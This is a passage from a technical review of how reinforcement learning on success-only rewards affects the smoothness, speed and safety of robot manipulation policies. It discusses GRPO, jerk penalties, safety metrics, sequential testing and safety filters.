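When all eight succeed, the signal vanishes, even if one rollout was gentle and the other seven were rough.

Rewarding rough and gentle successes equally doesn't by itself make a policy rougher. Suppose the policy shoves the bottle in half of its rollouts and reaches around it in the rest, and both methods succeed 90% of the time. Each method then has an average weight of zero, so only chance shifts the policy from one to the other.

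If the policy shoves and reaches around equally often, and shoving succeeds 95% of the time and reaching around 80%, the overall success rate is 87.5% and the standard deviation is about 0.33. In a large group, the average weight is then +0.23 for shoving and −0.23 for reaching around. Training makes the policy shove more, although reaching around is gentler and usually succeeds. If the shoved bottle often fell into the arm's path and caused failures, training would discourage shoving instead.

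Fan and colleagues found that robots break safety rules more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so RL could remove some rough behaviour by penalising the failures it causes. But failed rollouts also tend to last longer, which gives the robot more time to break a rule, so this evidence doesn't show how much rough behaviour RL would remove.

### SimpleVLA-RL and the pushed can

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, applied GRPO to their own version of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, with eight rollouts per group. They first trained it on demonstrations (SFT) and then continued with RL in simulation. These are the LIBERO success rates in percent:

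| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.6 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| The same, then RL | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| SFT, one demonstration per task | 63.6 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 17.3 | 48.9 |
| The same, then RL | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 96.9 |

With one demonstration per task, about half of the final success rate came from practice scored only by the success check. The demonstrator's way of working probably influenced this policy much less than it would have influenced one trained purely by imitation.

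Two other choices also loosened the tie to the demonstrations. Li and colleagues made the policy's actions more random during training, so that it would try more ways of doing each task. They also left out a common penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The quantity they maximised, averaged over many groups, was

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)$$

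Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $|\tau_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of an action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the old policy. The clip limits how much a single update can change that probability.

Dividing by the episode length slightly biases training towards quick successes, even though the reward does not depend on time. If two successful episodes have the same weight, each action in a 100-step episode has twice as much influence on the update as each action in a 200-step episode.

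Li and colleagues train only on groups of eight attempts that include both successes and failures. If all starting states were equally hard, a policy with a 91% success rate would succeed in every attempt in 47% of groups, and one with a 99.1% success rate would do so in 93%. As the policy improves, training concentrates on the starting states where it still sometimes fails, and the reward does not refine its behaviour in the states it has already mastered.

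The method also needs occasional successes to get started. On five tasks from the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, a model trained without demonstrations of the tasks had a success rate of zero both before and after RL. After SFT on 100 demonstrations per task, RL raised the average from 7.3% to 25.4%. RL can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces, so if the policy never tries a gentler way of doing a task, RL cannot reinforce it.

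#### Two readings of the push

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After RL, the policy sometimes pushed the can across the table to its target without grasping it. The same thing happened in tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

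They think the policy discovered a more efficient solution. In their view, SFT copies fixed patterns, while RL lets the policy find strategies that nobody demonstrated. They consider it an advantage of the 0/1 reward that the policy is free to grasp or push, since both earn the same reward when they succeed.

But the demonstrators may have lifted the can for a reason that the success check doesn't include. In that case, pushing it is a mild form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

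The right reading depends on whether the success check covers everything the user cares about. With a closed, sturdy can on a clear table, only the final position matters, and pushing avoids the risk of dropping the can. With an open can of paint, a delicate tabletop or a glass in the way, lifting is part of doing the job properly. The instruction also matters, because "move the can next to the pot" permits a push but "pick up the can" does not.

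The simulated examples fit the first reading reasonably well, because the stated objective was to get the can next to the pot. But the robot would have received the same reward with a glass in the way, as long as the can still got there. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but Li and colleagues don't say how often the robot pushed, so it is unknown how much pushing contributed to the increase.

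A success signal can also teach precision when imprecision causes failure. Li and colleagues ran their simulation-trained policies on two real arms, with 50 trials per task. In one task, a bottle fell over unless the arm lined up correctly on the first attempt, so a careless approach scored 0 without a separate measure of care. The SFT policy never succeeded at this task, and the RL policy succeeded in 14% of trials. Across four real tasks, average success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%.

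### Rougher motion after RL

The clearest evidence that RL can make motion rougher comes from *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compares two versions of OpenVLA on LIBERO, one trained by SFT and one further trained by RL. The table gives the gripper's average jerk in m/s³.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.383 | 0.402 | 0.374 |
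| RL | 0.360 | 0.390 | 0.407 | 0.448 | 0.402 |

Jerk rose on all four suites, by 7.5% on average and by 11% on LIBERO-Long. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the randomness of exploration and to a reward that arrives only at the end. They plotted the gripper's path in one task, where the robot puts a can of soup in a basket. The SFT policy moved in a smooth curve, while the RL policy made detours, doubled back and jittered near the can.

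Higher speed could explain part of the increase in jerk. Jerk grows with the cube of speed, so a robot that followed the same path 2.4% faster would have 7.5% more jerk. The detours in the plotted path suggest that speed does not explain the whole increase, but the plot shows only one task. Comparing completion times, or using a measure such as SPARC that barely changes with speed, could separate the effect of speed from that of the path.

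#### Adding jerk to the reward

Li and colleagues changed the reward so that a smooth success earns more than a rough one:

$$R = S\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert j_t\rVert\right)$$

$S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $j_t$ is the jerk at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\lambda = 0.2$ is the penalty weight. A failure earns 0 however smoothly the arm moved, so the robot can't earn reward by standing still.

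The penalty looks small. A success with an average jerk of 0.35 earns 0.93, and one with 0.45 earns 0.91. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the effect depends on the rest of the group. Here are two invented groups of eight, each with equal numbers of smooth and rough successes:

| Group | Smooth success | Rough success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 successes, 2 failures | +0.60 | +0.55 | −1.73 |
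| 8 successes | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |

While the policy still fails often, the jerk penalty has little effect, and training mainly improves task completion. Once every rollout in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only because of jerk, and dividing by their small spread turns that difference into a full-strength training signal. Training then makes jerky successes less likely instead of reinforcing them. This only works if the procedure keeps groups in which every rollout succeeds.

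With this reward, Li and colleagues report 13.8% smoother motion than with ordinary RL and 4.5% smoother motion than with SFT. Success rates were also higher than with the 0/1 reward. They rose from 84.5% to 85.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, and from 39.2% to 46.2% when averaged over four kinds of change to the test, such as new lighting or reworded instructions.

They also tested random noise in place of the jerk penalty. Noise can also create differences within an all-success group, but these differences carry no useful information. Average success across the standard test and the four altered ones was 46.5% with noise, 48.2% with the 0/1 reward and 54.1% with the jerk penalty. The benefit therefore seems to come from smoothness rather than from disturbing the reward.

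These results need confirmation. They come from simulation and from a single base model, OpenVLA, which is older and much weaker than current VLAs. The jerk comparison has no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of the 7.5% difference is due to variation between training runs. The two reported improvements also don't quite match the table. They should give the same value for the same policy, but a 13.8% reduction from 0.402 gives 0.347, while a 4.5% reduction from 0.374 gives 0.357.

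### Shorter and smoother motion after RL

Other experiments found more direct motion after RL. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained Octo-small, a small VLA, on ten simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. Starting from ten demonstrations per task, their RL method averaged 93% success, compared with 70% for SFT on the same demonstrations and 89% for SFT on 100 demonstrations per task.

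The RL policy also finished sooner. Its quickest rollouts averaged 42.17 steps, compared with 66.62 for SFT on ten demonstrations. To open a window, the SFT policy raised the arm before lowering it and pushing, while the RL policy went straight to the handle. To close a drawer, the SFT policy first found the handle, while the RL policy just pushed the drawer shut.

This is good evidence that RL can remove detours, but not that a 0/1 reward alone does so. Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate its own successes, using only those no longer than the longest expert demonstration. Their training discounted later rewards, so a quicker success was worth more. The step counts average only the shortest 10% of rollouts, so they are weak evidence about a typical rollout.

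Faster motion may also be rougher. In the drawer task, the length of the quickest rollouts fell from 78 steps to 18. A drawer that closes more than four times as fast may slam, but the study measured only success and rollout length, so its results can't show whether this happened.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, used RL to produce training data for a VLA. For each LIBERO task, they trained a small policy on a few human demonstrations, then improved it by RL with a reward for completing the task. They did this with both a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines a whole chunk of actions together, and a Gaussian policy, which draws its actions from a bell curve around a predicted value.

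The diffusion policies produced shorter rollouts and lower jerk than both the human demonstrations and the Gaussian policies. The Gaussian policies had the highest jerk. The 4,500 human demonstrations contained 3,007 steps of hesitation, while neither set of RL recordings contained any.

Yang and colleagues attribute the smoothness to how diffusion policies generate actions. The network refines a whole chunk of actions together, so its movements tend to fit one another, and an isolated jerk is harder to learn. The same reward therefore led to smoother or rougher motion than people's, depending on how the policy generated its actions. OpenVLA, which became rougher in the SmoothVLA experiment, chooses actions as discrete tokens, so its result may not carry over to VLAs that refine noise into chunks.

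The smoother data also worked better for training. When Yang and colleagues trained the VLA π0 on it, the model's success rate averaged 81.9%, compared with 76.6% with human data and 69.3% with the Gaussian data. On LIBERO-Long, however, human data did better (66% against 63%). The jerk measurements describe the recordings made by the small policies, so they don't show how smoothly the resulting VLA moved.

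### Safety violations by RL-trained policies

The table compares the two RL-trained policies in SafeVLA-Bench with the average of the 13 SFT policies that also had LIBERO success rates above 90%.

| Policy | Success rate (%) | Rollouts without a violation (%) | SBU (%) | VSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 SFT policies, average | 96.4 | 79.2 | 18.8 | 0.127 |
| RIPT-VLA-7B | 97.1 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 0.122 |
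| π-RL-130 | 93.0 | 76.4 | 20.0 | 0.135 |

Both RL-trained policies fall well within the range of the SFT policies. Their results are no evidence that RL makes robots much more dangerous, or that raising success rates through RL makes them safer.

π-RL-130 did stand out on LIBERO-Object, where 12.0% of its rollouts produced a contact force of 200 N or more, the highest share of all 18 policies. The share was 5.5% for π0 and 1.0% for π0.5. On LIBERO-Goal the order was reversed, with 18.5% for π-RL-130, 21.0% for π0 and 23.5% for π0.5. With so many policies and suites to compare, a single high value is weak evidence of a general effect.

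These are not controlled comparisons, because the policies differ in more than whether they were trained with RL. A proper test would run the same policy before and after RL from the same starting states and record contact forces as well as success. Ideally, it would also repeat the training with several random seeds, since RL might produce a rough method in one run and a gentle one in another.

### Rewards that depend on time

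Some developers reward speed as well as success. In *Z-1* (2026), the Zioneer Robot Team fine-tuned π0.5 on 24 tasks from the original RoboCasa benchmark and raised average success from 67.4% to 80.6%. On selected tasks, they also multiplied the reward for a success by $\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of action chunks until completion and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If all rollouts in a group succeed, the method weights each one by its reward minus the lowest reward in the group.

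With $\gamma = 0.99$, successes after 20, 30 and 40 chunks receive rewards of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.67. In a group of just these three, the weights are +0.15, +0.07 and 0. A group of successes now provides a signal, but only about time, so a quick success that shoves the bottle still gets a higher weight than a slower one that goes around it.

The Zioneer team compared this rule with ordinary normalisation, which gives slower successes negative weights. On the only task compared, moving an object from the stove to the counter, the negative weights cut completion time substantially, but the success rate rose more slowly than under the team's own rule, which also shortened rollouts. The team concludes that punishing slow successes can be too aggressive while the policy is still learning to complete the task reliably.

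#### The reward behind π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 learned from a reward that counts steps. Amin and colleagues define it as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the rollout succeeds} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it fails} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant, chosen so that failures always score badly. Successful episodes differ in reward only by their duration, so the reward does not penalize force. If the robot can save two seconds by banging a cup down, it gains two seconds' worth of reward, unless the bang causes a failure.

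π∗0.6 doesn't use GRPO. A second network, the value function, looks at the camera images and predicts the total reward still to come, which for a successful rollout is minus the number of steps left. The training procedure then compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with that prediction:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V_{t+N} - V_t$$

Suppose the value function predicts that the task will take 20 more seconds. After three seconds of good progress, it predicts 15. The advantage, in seconds, is $-3 - 15 + 20 = +2$. If the robot instead misses its grasp and the prediction is still 20 after those three seconds, the advantage is $-3 - 20 + 20 = -3$. The procedure labels actions with an advantage above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative, trains the policy on both kinds with their labels, and then conditions it on the positive label to generate actions.

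This method can mark a fumble as bad even if the rollout later succeeds, which GRPO with a single reward per rollout can't do. But a shove that neither delays the task nor makes failure more likely leaves the advantage unchanged.

Developers can still influence how a robot performs a task by changing what counts as success. In one test, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. They started each rollout from a layout in which the earlier policy often got the collar wrong. After two rounds of training with 600 rollouts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The reward formula was the same, but the policy learned to fold the shirt with the collar in the right position because the success label now included it. Adding a force limit to the label could work in the same way if the robot had a sensor to measure force.

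#### What the time penalty does to retries

With a plain 0/1 reward, a retry costs nothing as long as the robot finishes within the limit. With π∗0.6's reward, each retry costs the time it takes. This doesn't necessarily discourage the robot from trying again after a miss, because giving up would bring the much larger penalty for failure. If a retry takes $\tau$ steps and raises the chance of eventual success by $\Delta p$, it is worthwhile roughly when

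$$\Delta p \cdot C_{\text{fail}} > \tau$$

When $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large, this holds for almost any retry with a reasonable chance of working. The time penalty encourages the policy to avoid a first miss and to recover quickly if it does miss, but not to give up.

Training a robot to save time can even favour a method that needs more retries. Suppose a hasty grasp takes two seconds and works 60% of the time, while a careful one takes four seconds and works 95% of the time. By the retry formula, the hasty method needs 1.67 tries per success and the careful one 1.05. If the robot has enough time to keep trying, the hasty method takes 3.3 seconds per success on average and the careful one 4.2, so a robot trained to save time would choose the hasty method.

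The penalty for failure can reverse this choice if misses sometimes ruin the task. Suppose that 2% of hasty tries and 0.5% of careful ones knock the object out of reach. The hasty method then fails 3.2% of the time and the careful one 0.5%. The careful method earns more reward if the penalty for failure is greater than the total step penalty over about 36 seconds. The reward therefore discourages misses that lead to failure, but it penalizes recoverable misses only for the time they take.

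π∗0.6 also learned from experts, who took control during some rollouts to show it how to avoid a serious failure or recover from a mistake. Amin and colleagues labelled all the experts' corrective actions as positive, however long they took. The policy could therefore learn a slow, careful recovery that the time penalty alone might not have favoured.

Neither throughput nor success rate counts grasps, so the published gains in both could reflect either fewer misses or faster recovery. Telling which occurred would require counting the attempts per success before and after training, and timing each attempt.

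## Adding other measures to the success rate

Researchers have good reasons to keep using success rate. Anyone can compute it from a list of 1s and 0s, and a person watching a real-world trial can score it without any equipment. It has no units, so it works for any arm and any task, though a comparison is only fair if the rules are the same. People may disagree about whether a borderline rollout succeeded, but hardly anyone would deny that the robot should finish the task.

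Success rate can also separate policies well. In RoboEval, the benchmark for two-armed robots, Wang and colleagues compared measures by their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across policies divided by the mean). Success rate ranked highest, with a coefficient of at least 1.0 in every condition.

However, this statistic favours measures with a low average. On Pack Box, the six policies' success rates average 20% and have a coefficient of variation of about 1.1. Their failure rates contain the same information but average 80%, so their coefficient is only about 0.28.

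When nearly every policy succeeds, success rate has less room to vary. Fan and colleagues argue that safety still separates policies at that point. Among the fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90%, the standard deviation is 1.5 points for success rate and 2.1 for the success-but-unsafe rate (SBU). But SBU is also noisier, with a standard error of about 1.4 points at 800 rollouts per policy, compared with 0.7 for success rate. SBU measures a different property of these policies, but it doesn't distinguish them any more clearly.

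### A stricter success rule

The simplest addition is to count a rollout as a success only if the robot completes the task and breaks no safety rule. The result, called the safe success rate, is still one number, so a leaderboard can rank policies by it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses it as the main measure for a collision filter, and *MANIGUARD* does so for 200 simulated household tasks.

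The evaluator has to measure everything the rules mention, which is much harder on a real robot than in a simulator. Fan and colleagues reviewed the nine signals their rules use and found that standard equipment, such as joint encoders and gripper feedback, provides three. Another five need extra calibration or modelling, and some arms lack the necessary sensors. The last signal, how far bystander objects move, requires an additional tracking system, such as several cameras.

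The benchmark's designers usually set the limits. Fan and colleagues accept a limit only if it comes from a safety standard, a hardware specification, a physical reference or an earlier benchmark, not from the behaviour of the policies they are testing. They tried adding a rule on contact loads, and rescoring 600 stored rollouts took 1.3 seconds. But they left the rule out of the scores because they had taken its limit from the specifications of the arm's joints and could not justify applying it to a different quantity.

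Developers can game a stricter rule by training a policy to stay just inside each limit, for example by pushing objects 4.9 mm when the limit is 5 mm. The policy can also cause harm that no rule covers. And because a rollout with one violation scores zero, further violations in that rollout don't lower the score.

### A separate safety rate

Evaluators can instead keep the success rate unchanged and publish a safety rate beside it, the share of all rollouts that break no rule. This needs the same sensors and limits, but lets readers decide how much success they would give up for safety. Yang and colleagues propose a longer list of measures that includes path length, smoothness, time and the type of each failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong plan.

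Adding a second measure to the success rate can reduce the number of candidates for the best policy, even if it doesn't identify a single one. Fan and colleagues tested eighteen LIBERO policies, and for sixteen of them, another policy did at least as well on both success and safety. The other two were MolmoAct2 (97.9% success, 80.9% safety) and VLA-Adapter (97.6% success, 82.0% safety), and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

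A robot can achieve a high safety rate by doing nothing. In *MANIGUARD*, three VLAs with no training on its tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of rollouts, but they succeeded in less than 2%. In half to four fifths of the safe rollouts, the robot never touched a relevant object. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly points out that safety costs can be low because the robot took a safer path or because the rollout ended early.

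The remedy in *MANIGUARD* is to split the violation rate into two factors, where "engaged" means that the robot touched an object relevant to the task:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations, π0.5 engaged in 84% of rollouts, up from 41%, and its violation rate when engaged fell from 54% to 21%. Because it engaged more often, its overall violation rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%. SmolVLA also became safer when engaged, but it attempted the tasks so much more often that its overall violation rate more than doubled, from 16.8% to 37.3%.

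A robot that touches the right object once and then stops still counts as engaged and safe under the corrected rate, so readers need the success rate as well. The success rate is also not enough on its own. The fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%), but their violation rates were 23.8% and 17.5%.

### A weighted total

A weighted total combines several measures into one score. With weight $w$ on success, for example,

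$$\text{score} = w \cdot \mathrm{SR} + (1-w) \cdot \text{safety rate}$$

Here are two invented policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95 | 88 |
| Safety rate | 75 | 90 |
| Score with $w = 0.8$ | **91.0** | 88.4 |
| Score with $w = 0.5$ | 85.0 | **89.0** |
| Score with $w = 0.8$ and safety rescaled | 79.3 | **83.7** |

B overtakes A when $w$ drops below 0.68. In the last row, the weight is back at 0.8, but B wins because a safety rate of 70% now counts as 0 points and 100% as 100. Genua and colleagues point out that anyone who combines measures has to choose both the weights and the scaling.

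*Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) tests whether a head camera helps a robot that already has wrist cameras. Its score adds a bonus for high-quality execution to the credit for completing a task. A robot that finishes after repeated grasps, or takes more steps than the task's threshold, gets credit for completion but can lose the bonus. One camera setup can therefore complete more tasks than another and still receive a lower final score.

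The evaluator has to measure every component of a combined score, and the designers usually choose the weights, though they can also fit them to experts' judgements. Developers can work on whichever component is easiest to improve. If the components are added, speed can make up for broken glasses. Multiplying them limits this, as in the jerk-penalised reward, which gives a smooth failure a score of zero. If evaluators also publish the score for each component, readers can apply their own weights.

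### A ranking by human preference

In a preference ranking such as RoboArena's, people watch two policies attempt the same task and choose the one they prefer. The evaluator needs closely matched starting positions but no force sensors, and nobody has to write down limits or weights. Each judge applies their own, which lets them respond to things that nobody anticipated. It also makes the ranking hard to audit, because two judges may prefer the same policy for opposite reasons.

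Developers could game a ranking based on judges' preferences by making a robot's motion look quick and confident, since judges can't see how hard the gripper presses. Judges who recognise a policy may favour it, which is why RoboArena conceals the policies' names. The ranking is also only relative, so the top-ranked policy could still be too dangerous to use in a kitchen.

### Stopping a comparison early

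More detailed scores can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. A conventional test fixes that number in advance. If an evaluator checks the result after every rollout and stops as soon as it looks significant, false alarms become much more common. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called N-SCORE that allows the evaluator to check after every rollout.

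In trial $n$, the old policy scores $r_{0,n}$ and the new one $r_{1,n}$, both between 0 and 1. The evidence that the new policy is better starts at $X_0 = 1$ and changes after each trial:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big)$$

This works like repeated betting on the new policy. The procedure sets the stake $\xi_n$, which is between 0 and 1, using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the bets make no money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $X$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20. If the trials run out first, the test is inconclusive.

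With the stake fixed at 0.5, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.5 each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, so eight such trials in a row bring it from 1 to 25.6. The opposite result halves it. When both fail, a 0/1 score leaves $X$ unchanged, but with partial credit, two failures can still count as evidence. If the new policy completes three quarters of the task and the old one half, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.125.

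Snyder and colleagues applied the test to stored results from an earlier study, LBM 1.0, to see whether a pretrained policy outperformed one trained from scratch on each task. The results covered five real tasks with 50 rollouts per policy, and five simulated tasks with 200. For partial credit, the study had divided each task into equally weighted steps. The table shows how many rollouts each method used in total, counting the full budget when it reached no conclusion.

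| Method | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, an early-stopping test for 0/1 scores | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE with 0/1 scores | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE with partial credit | 286 | 598 |

Stopping early saved 22% to 25% of the real rollouts with 0/1 scores. With partial credit, N-SCORE saved 43% of the real rollouts and 70% of the simulated ones. No test using 0/1 scores detected a difference between the policies on the real tasks CutApple and CleanLitter within 50 rollouts per policy. With partial credit, N-SCORE detected one after 29 rollouts per policy on CutApple and 36 on CleanLitter.

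The method also works with continuous measures that have a minimum and a maximum. Snyder and colleagues used RoboArena's progress scores to rank four policies with 641 stored rollouts each. N-SCORE recovered the full ranking from about 1,420 of the roughly 2,560 rollouts, including only 18 of the weakest policy. WSR, an older general-purpose method, used 1,881. But on the LBM 1.0 results with partial credit, WSR did about as well as N-SCORE, and slightly better on the real robot (260 rollouts).

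These savings come partly from measuring something different. Partial credit shows which policy gets further on average, which may not be the one that finishes more often. A policy that always completes 80% of the task and then stalls averages 0.8 but never succeeds, while one that finishes 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.6. *Mind2Act World* (2026) reports both a progress score and the final success rate, so readers can spot such cases.

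Scaling also affects how many trials a comparison needs. If an evaluator divides peak force by 1,000 N to fit it between 0 and 1, a difference of 10 N becomes 0.01. Even at the maximum stake, with that difference in every trial, $X$ would take about 300 trials to reach 20.

The guarantee also assumes that trials are independent and come from the same conditions, so rearranging the laboratory halfway through could invalidate it. STEP remains the better choice for plain success rates, where N-SCORE is more conservative than necessary. The savings on real robots are based on a single pass through each stored dataset and could be larger or smaller with another set of rollouts.

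### Learning from pairs of successes

Additional measures can also provide a training signal. Fan and colleagues used their safety rules to retrain π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, where it already succeeded almost every time. They ran it eight times from each of 200 starting states, and 1,577 of the 1,600 rollouts succeeded. Of those, 202 broke a rule, nearly always by moving an object that wasn't part of the task more than 5 mm.

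They then formed 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same starting state. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that teaches a model to favour one example over another. Let $L_\theta(e)$ be the policy's average error in reproducing the actions of rollout $e$, and let $\Delta(e)$ be the change in that error since before training. For a safe rollout $e^+$ and an unsafe one $e^-$, training minimises

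$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big\{\beta\,[\Delta(e^+) - \Delta(e^-)]\big\}\Big) + \lambda\,L_\theta(e^+)$$

The first term falls as the policy gets better at reproducing the safe rollout relative to the unsafe one. The second term keeps the policy close to the safe rollout's actions. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each effect.

Fan and colleagues tested every version on the same 200 new starting states. The DPO figures are averages over three training runs, and every other method had one run. All figures are percentages.

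| Training | Success rate | Safety rate | SBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 85.0 | 14.5 |
| Copying random successes | 99.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 |
| Copying random safe successes | 99.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 98.7 | 90.8 | 8.2 |

The policy could not have learned this preference from success labels, because both rollouts in every pair would have scored 1. In the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier, two successes get the same reward, so neither is favored over the other. Safety did not improve when the training data was selected by success alone, as the row for random successes shows. There were also only 23 failures, too few to help much.

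Copying only safe successes barely helped, perhaps because most of the policy's successes were already safe. The pairs also included examples of what to avoid. But the methods differ in other ways, and a one-point difference represents only two rollouts.

All three DPO runs improved safety, to 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. Their success rates were 100%, 97.0% and 99.0%, so the average loss of 0.8 points may be due to chance. The safe success rate rose from 85.0% to 90.5%. These results cover one policy on ten tasks that also appeared in training, and training and testing used the same rules. They don't show whether the method would reduce excessive force or work on unfamiliar tasks.

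### Correcting commands while the robot moves

AEGIS, the filter from Hu and colleagues, steers the gripper around an obstacle that a vision-language model has picked out. The software encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and calculates $h$, roughly the gap between them. If the policy's command is $u_{\text{vla}}$, the robot carries out

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{vla}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -10\,h$$

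The constraint limits how fast the gripper can close the gap. At 5 cm, it can approach at up to 50 cm per second. At 1 cm, the limit is 10 cm per second, and at zero it can't come any closer. Commands that already satisfy the constraint pass through unchanged. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

On SafeLIBERO, the version of LIBERO with added obstacles, AEGIS raised π0.5's share of collision-free rollouts from 17.1% to 68.9% and its success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes names the wrong object, or the software underestimates the obstacle's size. The filter also doesn't protect the rest of the arm from hitting obstacles.

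The published rates don't include safe success, but they put bounds on it. Without AEGIS, at most 17.1% of rollouts could have been both successful and collision-free. With it, at least $67.5 + 68.9 - 100 = 36.4\%$ were, so AEGIS at least doubled the safe success rate.

### Whether safety costs success

In principle, a safety rule can't raise the highest achievable success rate, because it only rules out some ways of doing a task. But current policies are well below that maximum, so they can often improve in both safety and success rate.

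Several results suggest that success and safety are positively correlated. AEGIS raised success in three of SafeLIBERO's four suites. Fine-tuning on the safe demonstrations in *MANIGUARD* made policies more successful and safer when engaged. Huang and colleagues found more violations per opportunity in failed rollouts than in successful ones.

However, AEGIS lowered the success rate by eight points on SafeLIBERO's Long suite. *VLPSA* (2026) compares a filter for the whole arm with a version of Hu and colleagues' filter. Both raised the overall success rate and had similar safe success rates, but the whole-arm filter led to a third as many collisions. On the Object suite, though, the whole-arm filter lowered the success rate. In some failures, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

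Some of the lost successes are ones that a user might not want. On that same suite, the whole-arm filter nearly doubled the safe success rate while lowering the ordinary one. For AEGIS on the Long suite, the published rates don't show whether the safe success rate rose or fell. It was at most 16.5% without the filter and between 6.1% and 46.3% with it.
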